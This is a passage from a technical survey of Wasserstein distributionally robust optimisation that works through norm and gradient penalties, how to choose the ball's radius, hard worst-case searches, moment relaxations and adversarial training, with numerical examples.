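If the loss levels off, the penalty formula can fail when the radius is large. Chu and colleagues use the "hard sigmoid", which is 0 for scores below −1, 1 for scores above 1, and linear in between. For w = (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm and a single sample with score 0, the loss starts at 0.5, rises by 2.5 per unit of distance as the sample moves in the direction of w, and reaches 1 at a distance of 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the worst case is 0.75, which matches the formula. At ε = 1, the formula gives 3, but the loss never exceeds 1.

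The constant can depend on where the sample lies as well as on the size of the weights. If the sample's score is −3, the loss stays at 0 until the score passes −1. Probability has to move a distance of 0.8 to reach a loss of 1, so the best average rate of increase is 1.25 per unit of distance, half the steepest slope. The formula with L = 1.25 is exact up to ε = 0.8.

### Bounded inputs and non-linear models

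Limits on the inputs, such as pixel values that must lie between black and white, break the equality for a similar reason. In the single-sample logistic example, suppose that no possible input lies more than a distance of 1 from the sample. The worst case then moves a tenth of the probability that far, and the expected loss is at most 1.125 instead of 1.193. The norm penalty is still a valid upper bound, but it allows for inputs that cannot occur. Computing the exact worst case for logistic regression with bounded inputs is much harder. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call it intractable, though they point to a decomposition algorithm by Fengqiao Luo and Sanjay Mehrotra that can still solve such problems.

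The penalty can be exact even when the inputs are bounded. In another example by Chu and colleagues, the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is a form of cross-entropy, whose slope is unbounded near 0. For a sample at 0.4, the formula is exact for any radius below 0.4, and its constant depends on the sample's position.

It is harder to show that the worst case equals a norm penalty when the model is non-linear. A kernel support vector machine maps each input to a vector of features, often of infinite dimension, and applies a linear classifier to that vector. Xu and colleagues obtain the norm penalty for disturbances of the feature vectors, but such a disturbance may not correspond to any change in the input. With the common Gaussian kernel, two inputs are never more than √2 apart in feature space, so the distant points that the order 1 argument relies on do not exist. That kernel also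 makes distinct training samples separable, so the penalty may be only an upper bound even for disturbances of the features. The penalty still gives some protection against small changes in the input, because under mild conditions they cause only small changes in the features.

For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues propose a convex penalty that approximates the robust problem. A network's steepest slope may occur in a small region far from any sample, so a bound based on its overall Lipschitz constant can be much higher than the worst case. For small radii, penalising the gradient at the samples approximates the worst case more closely.

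### Is it only a renamed penalty?

One objection to the Wasserstein method is that it gives exactly the same model as a logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty whose coefficient is chosen by testing on held-out data. Also, for absolute error, the penalty is the same for Wasserstein distances of every order, whether the worst case moves every sample slightly or moves a tiny share of the probability very far. We therefore can't tell from the penalty alone what kind of change in the data it guards against.

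The objection is correct about the fitted model, but it takes the norm as given. Xu and colleagues argue that knowledge of the noise should determine the norm. If every sensor can be slightly off at once, it is natural to measure movement in the ℓ∞ norm, which leads to an ℓ1 penalty. If the errors share a fixed total, which may all fall on one sensor, the ℓ1 norm is more suitable and leads to an ℓ∞ penalty. The penalty affects which model is chosen. For example, the weights (3, 4) and (7, 0) have the same ℓ1 norm, but their ℓ∞ norms are 4 and 7, so only the ℓ∞ penalty favours spreading the weight over two sensors.

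The noise may also differ between features. If errors in one feature are typically ten times as large as in another, the ground cost of moving it should be a tenth as large, which multiplies its weight by ten in the penalty. Xu and colleagues see the common practice of rescaling features to equal variance as an implicit choice of this kind. When the noise is unknown, they suggest looking for a suitable norm by splitting the data in two, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the direction and size of the differences.

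The equivalence also lets us interpret the regularisation coefficient in terms of how far the data may shift. Few people have a prior belief about the coefficient itself, but an engineer may know how far a sensor drifts. The bound holds for any distribution in the ball, even if the new data come from a different source. By contrast, the standard explanation for penalties, that they restrict model complexity, usually assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

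Xu and colleagues go further and present robustness as the reason regularised support vector machines generalise well. They prove that robustness is enough to derive a known guarantee for large samples. This does not show that norm penalties succeed in practice because they protect against disturbances, since the complexity argument may explain the same success.

### Shrinking towards prior knowledge

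The best answer to the objection would be a useful penalty that nobody had thought of before. The label term in the 2015 logistic model is one candidate. Wang and colleagues offer another, for cases where a model from a larger, related dataset already exists. A hospital with few patients, for example, might have weights θ fitted to national records. An ordinary norm penalty shrinks the new weights towards zero without using θ.

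Wang and colleagues change the ground cost so that an input can move only in directions that leave the old prediction θ · x unchanged. Any other move has infinite cost. The ball becomes smaller, and ‖w‖∗ in the penalty is replaced by

min over a of ‖w − aθ‖∗

where a is any real number. This is the distance from w to the line through zero and θ. It arises because nature can no longer exploit the part of w that agrees with θ. For w = (3, 4), θ = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. With movement in the ℓ∞ norm, it falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The replacement is exact for squared error with order 2, and for the logistic and hinge losses with order 1.

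Because a can take any value, the new model can keep the direction of θ but change its scale, or reverse its sign if the old model points the wrong way. As the radius grows, the weights approach the best multiple of θ instead of zero. With several old models, the line becomes the set of all linear combinations of their weights. A softer version, for modellers who only partly trust the old model, assigns a finite transport cost to moves that change its prediction.

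In simulations averaged over 100 runs, Wang and colleagues estimated θ from 800 samples of a related problem and varied the correlation between the old and new weights from 0.3 to 0.95. In classification with 150 features and 20 new samples, their method was up to 2 percentage points more accurate than a competing method for transferring knowledge. With 50 or 80 new samples, the two performed similarly. In regression with 100 features, their method clearly beat its competitor unless the old and new weights were highly correlated. All the transfer methods did much better than the ordinary Wasserstein method, but that method did not use the 800 extra samples, so the comparison mostly measures the value of more data.

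This ground cost is also justified differently from the one for sensors. There is no reason to expect a faulty sensor to leave θ · x unchanged, and the new penalty gives no protection if the inputs shift in the direction of θ. Wang and colleagues chose the cost for the shrinkage it produces, not because disturbances that leave θ · x unchanged are likely. Their result shows that the Wasserstein framework can generate useful penalties, but this penalty's merit depends more on the quality of the old model than on robustness to a plausible change in the data.

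## Penalties on the gradient, and how large the ball should be

The exact norm penalties require a score that is linear in the sample. For a non-linear model with a smooth loss, the worst case is close to the average loss plus a penalty when the radius ε is small. The penalty is ε times an average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the sample x, not the model's parameters. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) proved this in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* for radii that shrink as data accumulate. In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) proved a version for general nominal distributions, including continuous ones, and calculated how the chosen model changes with the radius.

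### The worst case at a small radius

Let g_i = ‖∇ℓ(x_i)‖∗ be the slope of the loss at sample i in its steepest direction. If nature moves the sample a short distance r_i in that direction, the loss rises by about g_i r_i. The inner maximisation is then approximately

max over r_1, …, r_N of (1/N) Σ g_i r_i, subject to (1/N) Σ r_i^p ≤ ε^p

Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives the maximum. For p above 1 and q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1,

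worst expected loss ≈ average loss + ε ( (1/N) Σ g_i^q )^(1/q)

Nature reaches this value by moving each sample in proportion to g_i^(q−1). A higher order p gives a lower power q, so the steepest samples count for less. With two samples whose gradients have sizes 2 and 6, the averages are:

| Order p | Power q | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.82 |
| 2 | 2 (root mean square) | 4.47 |
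| 3 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| ∞ | 1 (plain mean) | 4 |

In the earlier example, with data 1 and 3, loss x², order 2 and ε = 0.5, the gradients are 2 and 6, and their root mean square is 4.47. The approximation therefore gives 5 + 0.5 × 4.47 = 7.24, against the exact 7.49. The moves it predicts, 0.2236 and 0.6708, are exact. The missing 0.25 comes from the curvature of x², which makes the loss rise faster as the samples move.

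*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds this error for order 2. If the gradient changes by at most H times the distance moved, the error is at most Hε². For x², H = 2 and the actual error is ε², half the bound. The error is only 0.0025 at ε = 0.05, but it grows to 4 at ε = 2. There the approximation gives 13.9 and the exact value is 17.9.

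At order 1, the gradient penalty can be too small. As p falls to 1, the average becomes the largest gradient at any sample, but a distribution in the ball can also put a little probability on distant points where the loss is steeper. In the earlier logistic example with w = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and a single sample at margin 0, the gradient has size 2.5, so the approximate penalty is 0.25, but the exact penalty is 0.5. The exact penalty is twice the approximation however small the radius is. For order 1, Gao and colleagues therefore let N grow and assume that the true distribution has a continuous density, so that some sample eventually lands where the loss is almost at its steepest. Bartl and colleagues consider only orders above 1, and require the gradient to grow no faster than distance to the power p − 1.

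### When the approximation misleads

Even for order 2, a gradient can be tiny at the data and large further away. The order-2 increases already given for a single logistic sample, with the same w and ε, show this when set beside the gradient penalty:

| Margin of the sample | Gradient penalty | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.006 |

At margin 10 the approximation is too low by a factor of more than 200. The worst case moves a small share of the probability far enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one, and the gradient at the sample doesn't reflect this. The formula is still correct as the radius shrinks to zero, but here the radius must be well below 0.0004 for it to be accurate. So a classifier that fits its training data confidently can have a gradient penalty near zero without being robust.

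Kinks cause a similar problem. Suppose the loss is max(0, x − 1), the only sample is at 0.9 and the order is 2. The gradient there is zero, so the approximation predicts no increase at any radius. But at ε = 0.5 the worst case moves the sample to 1.4, where the loss is 0.4.

If the nominal distribution is continuous, the kink has probability zero and the first-order formula can still hold. Bartl and colleagues use it to price a call option, which pays the amount by which a share price exceeds a fixed strike price. The share costs 1 today, the strike is 1.2, and the Black–Scholes price of the option is about 0.021. The payoff's slope is 1 above the strike and 0 below it. Pricing theory also requires every distribution in the ball to have the same mean, so the formula uses the standard deviation of the slope, about 0.36, instead of its root mean square. A radius of 0.01 therefore raises the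 option's price by about a sixth, to about 0.025.

Adding a second-order term can keep the approximation accurate at larger radii. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives this term by applying the first-order moves to the curvature of the loss. For x², it adds exactly the missing ε². In a numerical example, the linear approximation deviates clearly from the true worst case once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order one remains close. The proof needs gradients bounded away from zero, a form of strong concavity, and a nominal distribution with no probability on single points. The first condition excludes the confident classifier, and the last excludes a finite dataset. The formula can still be right when its assumptions fail, as it is for x².

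### How the chosen model moves

Bartl and colleagues also show that, for small ε, the robust model differs from the one with the lowest average loss by an amount proportional to ε. Suppose a least-squares model has two uncorrelated features with mean square 1, an RMSE of 1 and ordinary weights of (3, −0.5), and that ε = 0.1. The ℓ1 penalty moves both weights towards zero by 0.1, to (2.9, −0.4). The ℓ2 penalty shrinks both weights by the same percentage, to about (2.90, −0.48). In a simulation of the square-root lasso with 2,000 observations and ten features, the small-ε approximation closely matched the exact changes.

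Re-optimising changes the weights much more than it improves the worst-case loss. With the ℓ1 penalty, the worst-case RMSE of the ordinary weights is 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.35, and re-optimising lowers it only to 1.34. Halving ε cuts the gain to about a quarter. Bartl and colleagues prove that re-optimising gives no first-order gain unless several models tie for the lowest average loss and one has smaller gradients. At very small radii, the theory is therefore more useful for measuring how fragile a model is than for finding a better one.

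### A ball that contains the true distribution

How large ε should be depends on what the ball is meant to guarantee. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose it so that, with probability at least 1 − β, the ball contains the true distribution. The worst-case loss then bounds the true expected loss for every model and every loss function at once. As *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) recounts, they assumed light tails, meaning that the expected value of exp(‖x‖^a) is finite for some a > 1. A theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin then says that, for order 1 and ε ≤ 1,

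probability that the ball misses the true distribution ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(d, 2))

Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives

ε = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ N) )^(1/max(d, 2))

In high dimension this radius shrinks like N^(−1/d). Leaving out the constants, the rate gives:

| Samples | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

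With d = 10, halving the radius takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data, an example of what statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. At the rate N^(−1/2), it takes only four times as much.

A better proof cannot remove this dependence on dimension. To turn N points into a distribution spread over a d-dimensional region, probability has to move from the points into the space between them. Balls of radius r around the points cover a volume proportional to N r^d, so they cover half the region only if r is at least a constant times N^(−1/d). Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cite the precise result that every distribution on N points is at least a constant times N^(−1/d) away from any distribution whose support fills some region of the space. A Wasserstein ball around the data with a smaller radius cannot contain the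 true distribution if it is of this kind.

The constants c₁ and c₂ are a further obstacle because they depend on the tails of the unknown distribution. Even where explicit constants exist, the resulting radius is often too large to be useful.

### Asking only for the right model

Let θ∗ be the best model under the true distribution. In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) choose the smallest radius for which, with a given confidence, the ball contains some distribution under which θ∗ is optimal. The ball does not need to contain the true distribution when the goal is to choose a model.

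Suppose a newsvendor wants to estimate mean demand and uses the loss (x − θ)², so that θ∗ is the true mean. A distribution makes θ∗ optimal exactly when its mean is θ∗. For every order p, shifting all the records by the same amount gives them that mean at the smallest Wasserstein distance, so the required radius is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. By the central limit theorem, that distance is below 1.96σ/√N about 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 and 100 records, ε is 0.98 newspapers.

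In d dimensions the same argument gives the distance between two mean vectors, which also shrinks like N^(−1/2). The distance grows with d, but halving it always takes four times the data. Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the ball has to capture only θ∗, which consists of d numbers, rather than a whole probability distribution, which is infinite-dimensional.

For other losses, the optimality condition is that the expected gradient of the loss in θ equals zero. The method finds the least transport cost of moving the data so that they satisfy this condition at θ∗, and uses the distribution of that cost over repeated samples. The loss must be convex in θ. Its gradient in θ must have finite variance and vary smoothly with x, and moving the samples must be able to change every part of the condition. Orders above 1 also need limits on how fast the gradient's derivative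 grows.

For the square-root lasso with d features, the rule gives a radius proportional to z/√N, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/(2d), and 1 − α is the confidence level. Going from 10 features to 1,000 at 95% confidence raises z by less than half, from 2.81 to 4.06. In tests on simulated and real data, models with this radius performed about as well as models tuned by cross-validation, and the rule avoids refitting the model for many candidate radii.

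Most of this theory is asymptotic, with N growing while d stays fixed, so it does not cover a problem with 50 samples and 40 features. The high-dimensional lasso result is an exception, but it still requires N to be much larger than the square of log d.

### Bounding the loss at any sample size

Gao obtained a guarantee for finite samples. With a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

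true expected loss ≤ worst expected loss in the ball + a remainder of order 1/N

for all models under consideration simultaneously. The ball usually does not contain the true distribution. The bound holds because the sampling error of a loss and the Wasserstein penalty both depend on how steep the loss is.

For order 1 and a single model whose loss has Lipschitz constant L, Gao's result says that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

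true expected loss ≤ average loss + L √(τt/N)

where τ measures how spread out the true distribution is. When the order-1 worst case is exactly the average loss plus εL, a radius of √(τt/N) is enough. For samples that lie within a region of diameter 1, Gao's theorem allows τ = 2. With N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.077 whatever the dimension. To cover 1,000 candidate models at once, each must fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000, which raises the radius only to 0.14. An infinite family needs a finite grid of models that comes close to all the others. For a smooth family with d parameters, this gives a radius of order √(d/N), again up to logarithms, and a finer argument removes the dependence on d in some cases.

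One assumption is that the true distribution P satisfies a transport-information inequality, meaning that W_p(Q, P) is at most √(τ × relative entropy of Q from P) for every distribution Q. For order 1, this is equivalent to P having tails that fall off about as fast as a normal distribution's, and every bounded distribution qualifies. The inequality is stricter for order 2, but normal distributions still satisfy it. The other assumption is about the loss. For order 1, it must be Lipschitz and reach its steepest slope far from the data, and for order 2 it must have a Lipschitz gradient.

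Other results relax some of these conditions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had proved a finite-sample N^(−1/2) rate for linear models under the order-1 distance. Wu and colleagues extended it to every order and to criteria other than the average, such as conditional value-at-risk, but kept the linear score, which is a single number however many features there are. In 2023, Waïss Azizian, Franck Iutzeler and Jérôme Malick removed the remainder for general classes of models on bounded sample spaces, so that the worst-case loss itself bounds the true loss.

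W_1 takes account of every function with Lipschitz constant 1, most of which are irrelevant to the decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) instead uses a distance based on a targeted class of functions. The radius then shrinks like N^(−1/2) up to logarithms, and the chosen model approaches the best one as fast as under empirical risk minimisation.

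### Independent blocks

A guarantee for one family of losses can be too narrow for control problems, where engineers may solve many optimisation problems in sequence under the same uncertainty. A set that contains the true distribution covers all of them. Chaouach and colleagues keep this stronger requirement, that the set contain the true distribution, but assume that the sample consists of independent blocks, such as the disturbances acting on separate robots.

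When the variables split into independent blocks, the ambiguity set can be built from a Wasserstein ball for each block. It contains every distribution that combines one member of each ball independently. The rate at which the radius shrinks as data are added then depends only on the dimension of the largest block. If ten dimensions split into two independent blocks of five, halving the radius takes 2^5 = 32 times the data, compared with 2^10 = 1,024 times for a single ten-dimensional ball. This result assumes bounded samples and, for the Wasserstein distance of order 1, blocks of at least three dimensions.

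The gain comes from centring the ball on a better nominal distribution. Because the two blocks are independent, any recorded value of the first can be paired with any recorded value of the second. Six samples therefore give 36 plausible combinations, and the nominal distribution puts equal weight on each.

This adds computation, because a thousand samples, each split into two blocks, give a million combinations, and using duality directly requires a search for each. If the loss is a sum or product of separate terms for the blocks, the problem splits and the searches stay manageable. Other losses are harder to handle because the set is not convex, since mixing distributions with independent blocks generally gives one whose blocks are dependent. Chaouach and colleagues enlarge the set to a convex one, in which a single transport plan has a separate budget for each block. The dual of the enlarged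 problem has one multiplier λ per block.

All of this assumes that the robots are disturbed independently. If a storm disturbs them all together, the first set excludes the true distribution however large its balls are. The convex set can include it, but the guarantee with the smaller radius no longer holds.

### Cross-validation

Gao notes that, despite these theorems, practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts. For each candidate radius ε, they fit the model on four parts and measure its loss on the fifth, repeating until each part has been held out once. They then choose the ε with the lowest average held-out loss.

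Tuning the radius on held-out data can give a very different value from the theory. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) compares tuning with an explicit theoretical radius and with a bootstrap estimate, which resamples the data to estimate the distance to the true distribution. Tuning gave substantially smaller radii and worked well in the experiments, but it did not ensure that the conditions of the theory held. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that the high-probability guarantee no longer follows when the radius is chosen by a rule of thumb. It suggests taking a starting value from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out data to set the width of prediction intervals. That value indicates a sensible scale but does not guarantee that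 the ball contains the true distribution.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tracks three radii separately, at sample sizes from 10 to 10,000: the one that cross-validation selects, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one whose worst-case loss is at least the test loss in 95% of trials. Only the third is meant to provide a safe bound.

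In a regression with one feature of mean square 1, noise of standard deviation 1, a true weight of 3 and N = 100, sampling error in the ordinary least-squares weight adds about 0.01 to the true mean squared error. With order 2 and ε = 1/√N = 0.1, the robust method shrinks the weight by about 0.1, which adds another 0.01. The robust model's true error is therefore about 1.02 on average, instead of 1.01. Its worst-case value is about 1.68, which is a valid but loose upper bound on the true error. More generally, the large-sample formula of Bartl and colleagues implies that with d fixed and ε = 1/√N, the shift towards robustness adds to the average error at leading order. Cross-validation would tend to pick a smaller radius here, which is the right choice for prediction. With many features and few samples, shrinkage can remove more error from noise than it adds through bias, so a larger radius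 can improve predictions too.

Neither cross-validation nor a radius that shrinks with N prepares a model for a change in the source of the data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that most existing bounds need the radius to vanish as data accumulate, which makes the method a way to reduce overfitting. The hospital's miscalibrated machine puts the new scans 0.08 away from the old ones, however many old scans there are. By the triangle inequality, adding 0.08 to a radius that covers the old distribution is enough to cover the new one. Cross-validation on the old scans cannot show that this addition is needed, because the training and test scans come from the same machine. Holding out all the scans from one machine at a time would be a better test, if the hospital has several machines and they differ in the way that future machines will.

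## When the search for the worst case is hard

Duality reduces the worst case to one search per sample for the point x' that maximises ℓ(x') − λ‖x' − x_i‖^p. This search can be too hard to carry out. If the expression has a single peak, a method that always moves uphill will find it. For losses made of a few concave pieces, the same method works on each piece separately. Many other losses produce several peaks, and moving uphill from the sample may not lead to the highest.

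Suppose that the loss is close to 0 at a sample, 1 at a point 1 unit to the right and 5 at a point 3 units to the left. With order 2 and λ = 0.2, the right-hand point scores 1 − 0.2 × 1² = 0.8 and the left-hand point scores 5 − 0.2 × 3² = 3.2. A search that moves right stops near 0.8. The reported worst-case loss is then too low, because the dual formula gives an upper bound only if each search finds the highest score.

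The transport cost sometimes removes the extra peaks, as it did earlier for the loss x² under order 2, where the cost curves more sharply than the loss once λ is above 1. But when the loss depends on interactions among many uncertain quantities, the extra peaks may remain despite the transport cost.

### A planning problem that is NP-hard

In two-stage planning, where a firm chooses θ now and responds once it knows x, the loss is the value of a linear program:

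ℓ(θ, x) = min over responses v ≥ 0 of a · v, subject to Av = B(x)θ + b(x)

Computing this loss for a known x is quick, so empirical risk minimisation is routine. The worst case requires maximising it over x. Linear programming duality rewrites the minimum as a maximum over a vector u of prices:

ℓ(θ, x) = max over u of u · (B(x)θ + b(x)), subject to Aᵀu ≤ a

If B and b depend linearly on x, the loss is a maximum of linear functions of x and therefore convex. Minimising a convex function is easy, but maximising one can require comparing a huge number of corners.

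For example, suppose that demand at each of 50 sites lies between 0 and 1, and that a firm pays the absolute difference in demand between every two linked sites. Each difference is the value of a small linear program. The highest total occurs at a corner, where every site's demand is 0 or 1, and it equals the number of links between the sites at 0 and the sites at 1. If the radius is large enough to move all the probability to that corner, finding the worst case means splitting the sites into two groups with as many links between them as possible. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no method solves every instance efficiently unless P = NP. With 50 sites there are about 10^15 corners to compare.

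Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Grani Hanasusanto and Daniel Kuhn with the general result, proved in 2018, that the two-stage problem is NP-hard for large enough radii, even when the response costs *a* are known. In 2020 Weijun Xie extended this to every positive radius, for orders above 1 with the ℓp norm as ground distance and no limits on the samples. Under those conditions, the problem remains NP-hard even when the ball is small.

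### Replacing points with moments

A search that is hard in general can still have good approximations. Zhang and Zhong treat losses that are polynomials in x, or maxima of a few polynomials. When the order p is even and the ground distance is Euclidean, each search maximises a polynomial. They look for a distribution of points instead of a single point x', and describe it by its moments, the expected values of products of its coordinates. The expected value of a polynomial is linear in these moments.

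The polynomial 2x² − x⁴ has peaks of height 1 at x = −1 and x = 1 and a dip at 0. If x is random, and y₂ and y₄ are the expected values of x² and x⁴, then the expected value of the polynomial is 2y₂ − y₄. The variance of x² cannot be negative, so y₄ is at least y₂², and the expected value is at most 2y₂ − y₂². This bound has a single peak at y₂ = 1, where it equals 1, the maximum of the original polynomial.

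The general method requires the expected value of q(x)² to be nonnegative for every polynomial q up to degree k. This is a condition on a matrix of moments, and semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can handle it. In several dimensions, some lists of numbers meet the condition but are not the moments of any distribution. The maximum found by the relaxed search can therefore be above the true maximum but never below it, so the worst-case bound stays valid. A larger k excludes more of these lists, but the problem grows quickly. Ten uncertain quantities have 65 moments up to degree 2, 1,000 up to degree 4 and 8,007 up to degree 6.

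In earlier theory, the gap closed as k grew. Zhang and Zhong keep k fixed and let the radius shrink as data accumulate. They prove that the relaxed decision's worst-case loss is within a constant times ε of the best if the allowed decisions form a bounded set, p is at least the degree of the loss, and 2k is at least as large as every degree involved. For two-stage problems with linear dependence on x, order 2 is enough if the prices u are bounded. If they are unbounded, the relaxation can give an infinite value even when the worst case is finite, and Zhang and Zhong propose a stronger version for such problems.

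This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the decision from empirical risk minimisation satisfies a bound of the same order. That bound holds because, under the same conditions, the worst-case loss of any decision exceeds its average loss by at most a constant times ε. For a single polynomial with suitable convex constraints, the relaxation's gap shrinks faster, at the rate ε². In other cases, the experiments are better evidence than the guarantee of whether the relaxation captures the benefit of robustness.

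One experiment fits 66 coefficients of a quadratic formula in ten inputs, using absolute error. With ten samples, the average test error over ten repetitions was 0.209 for empirical risk minimisation and between 0.123 and 0.125 for the relaxed robust method at every radius tried. With 100 samples, the errors were closer, at 0.059 for empirical risk minimisation and 0.056 or 0.057 for the relaxed method. In another run, Zhang and Zhong gave the exact non-concave searches to a commercial solver with a limit of ten minutes. The solver did not finish 25 of the 40 robust problems, while the relaxation finished all of them. Where both finished, their results differed by at most 0.002.

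The gains were much smaller in a two-stage production problem with 20 ingredients, ten products and 30 uncertain quantities. With ten samples, average profit on new data was 17.34 without robustness and between 17.33 and 17.38 with it. This difference was far smaller than the variation between repetitions. The robust method took four to seven minutes, while the non-robust method took eight seconds.

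On a smaller version with 90 samples, the moment relaxation took about five or six minutes, and an earlier relaxation by Hanasusanto and Kuhn took 52 to 60 minutes. The slower method was sometimes more accurate. At the largest radius, it guaranteed a worst-case profit of 8.76, compared with 8.20 for the moment relaxation. Both figures are valid lower limits, so the moment relaxation underestimated the worst-case profit by at least 0.56. The decisions from both methods earned 9.84 on new data.

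### Independent draws from one unknown distribution

Knowledge that makes the ambiguity set smaller can also make the problem harder. Suppose each sample records demand on two days, and the modeller knows that the days are independent and have the same distribution. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, place a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the nominal distribution of a single day. Their ambiguity set contains only the joint distributions in which both days independently follow the same P from that ball. For order 2, an ordinary ball around the two-day nominal distribution needs a transport budget of 2ε² to include all of these, and it then also includes many distributions in which the days are dependent.

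Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of demand from its forecast on two days, let the nominal distribution put both at 0, and let the loss be (x₁ − x₂)²/2. If the deviations are drawn independently from P, the expected loss is the variance of P, which is at most ε². It equals ε² when P puts equal probability on ε and −ε. The ordinary ball also allows the second deviation to be the opposite of the first, which doubles the worst case to 2ε².

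The excess can grow without limit as ε increases. If the nominal deviations are 1 and −1 with equal probability and the loss is −x₁x₂, the expected loss for independent days is minus the square of their mean, so it never exceeds 0, but the worst case in the ordinary ball is at least ε².

The tighter set is not convex, and neither is the set that Chaouach and colleagues build from independent blocks. For example, mixing "both days at 0" with "both days at 1" gives two days that are always equal, so they are not independent. The expected loss also contains products of unknown probabilities, one for each day. The duality argument needs a linear problem, so it no longer applies.

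Kharitenko and colleagues approximate the set from outside. They imagine M days instead of two, average the loss over all ordered pairs of days, and use an ordinary ball for the M days with a budget of Mε². This changes nothing if the days are independent and identically distributed. For other distributions, it limits how bad the worst case can be, because two days can be exact opposites but three cannot all be opposites of one another. In the example with loss −x₁x₂, the bound is at most (1 + ε)²/(M − 1). For ε = 1 this is 4 with two days, 1 with five and 0.1 with 41, while the true value is 0. With equal balls for each day, even the version with M = 2 is at least as tight as the convex set that Chaouach and colleagues use.

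The bounds never increase with M, but they need not reach the true worst case. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence whose distribution does not depend on the order of its terms is a mixture of independent sequences. In the limit, P can therefore be random, and the distributions drawn have to satisfy the transport budget only on average. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that this freedom does not raise the worst case for concave losses when the ground cost is convex and the loss grows more slowly than the cost. But for the loss x₁x₂² with a nominal value of 0, the true worst case is ε³ and every relaxation gives infinity.

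The size of the relaxed problem is a more immediate limit. For two days and a nominal distribution on N points, it grows like M^(N+2) in their formulation for concave piecewise linear losses, so with ten points, doubling M makes the problem about 4,096 times as large. Their numerical test of the bounds used two points, and the bound levelled off by M = 50, well below the value for the ordinary ball.

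### Fixing a high price on movement

A neural network's loss is neither made up of a few concave pieces nor a low-degree polynomial. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for neural networks that Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi proposed in 2018. The method uses order 2 and fixes the penalty λ instead of the radius. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most H times the distance moved. The transport cost λ‖x' − x_i‖² has curvature 2λ, so if λ is above H/2, it outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The loss minus the transport cost is then strongly concave, which means it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and it has exactly one peak.

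Training alternates between inputs and weights:

1. Take a few samples and, starting from each x_i, use gradient ascent to find the x' with the highest ℓ(θ, x') − λ‖x' − x_i‖².
2. Compute the gradient of ℓ(θ, x') with respect to the weights θ, holding x' fixed.
3. Move the weights a small step against the average of these gradients, and repeat.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding x' fixed. When a maximum has a single maximiser, its gradient with respect to the weights can be computed as if the maximiser did not depend on them. If the searches are exact, step 2 therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the robust objective. With exact searches, weak duality also gives a certificate that, for every radius ε, the worst expected loss in the ball around the training data is at most λε² plus the average value found by the searches. The weights may still not be optimal, since a network's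 loss is generally not convex in its weights.

The condition on λ can severely limit how far the search moves the samples. If the loss has a gradient of size g at a sample, the search moves that sample by at most g/(2λ − H). If g = 10 and H = 10,000, the method needs λ above 5,000, and at λ = 10,000 no such sample moves further than 0.001. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation for neural networks. Even the steepest slope of a network is NP-hard to compute, and loose upper limits for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reach about a million. Bounding how fast the slope changes is generally no easier. A λ that is certain to be large enough keeps the inputs so close to the data that training resembles empirical risk minimisation.

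A smaller λ allows larger moves, but the objective being searched can then have several peaks. Gradient ascent finds a local peak, which may not be the highest, so the certificate no longer holds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the resulting error for losses that are convex in the weights. After t training steps, the robust objective of the averaged model exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant divided by √t, plus the average shortfall of the searches. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second remains if the searches stay poor.

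### One budget for each image, or one for all

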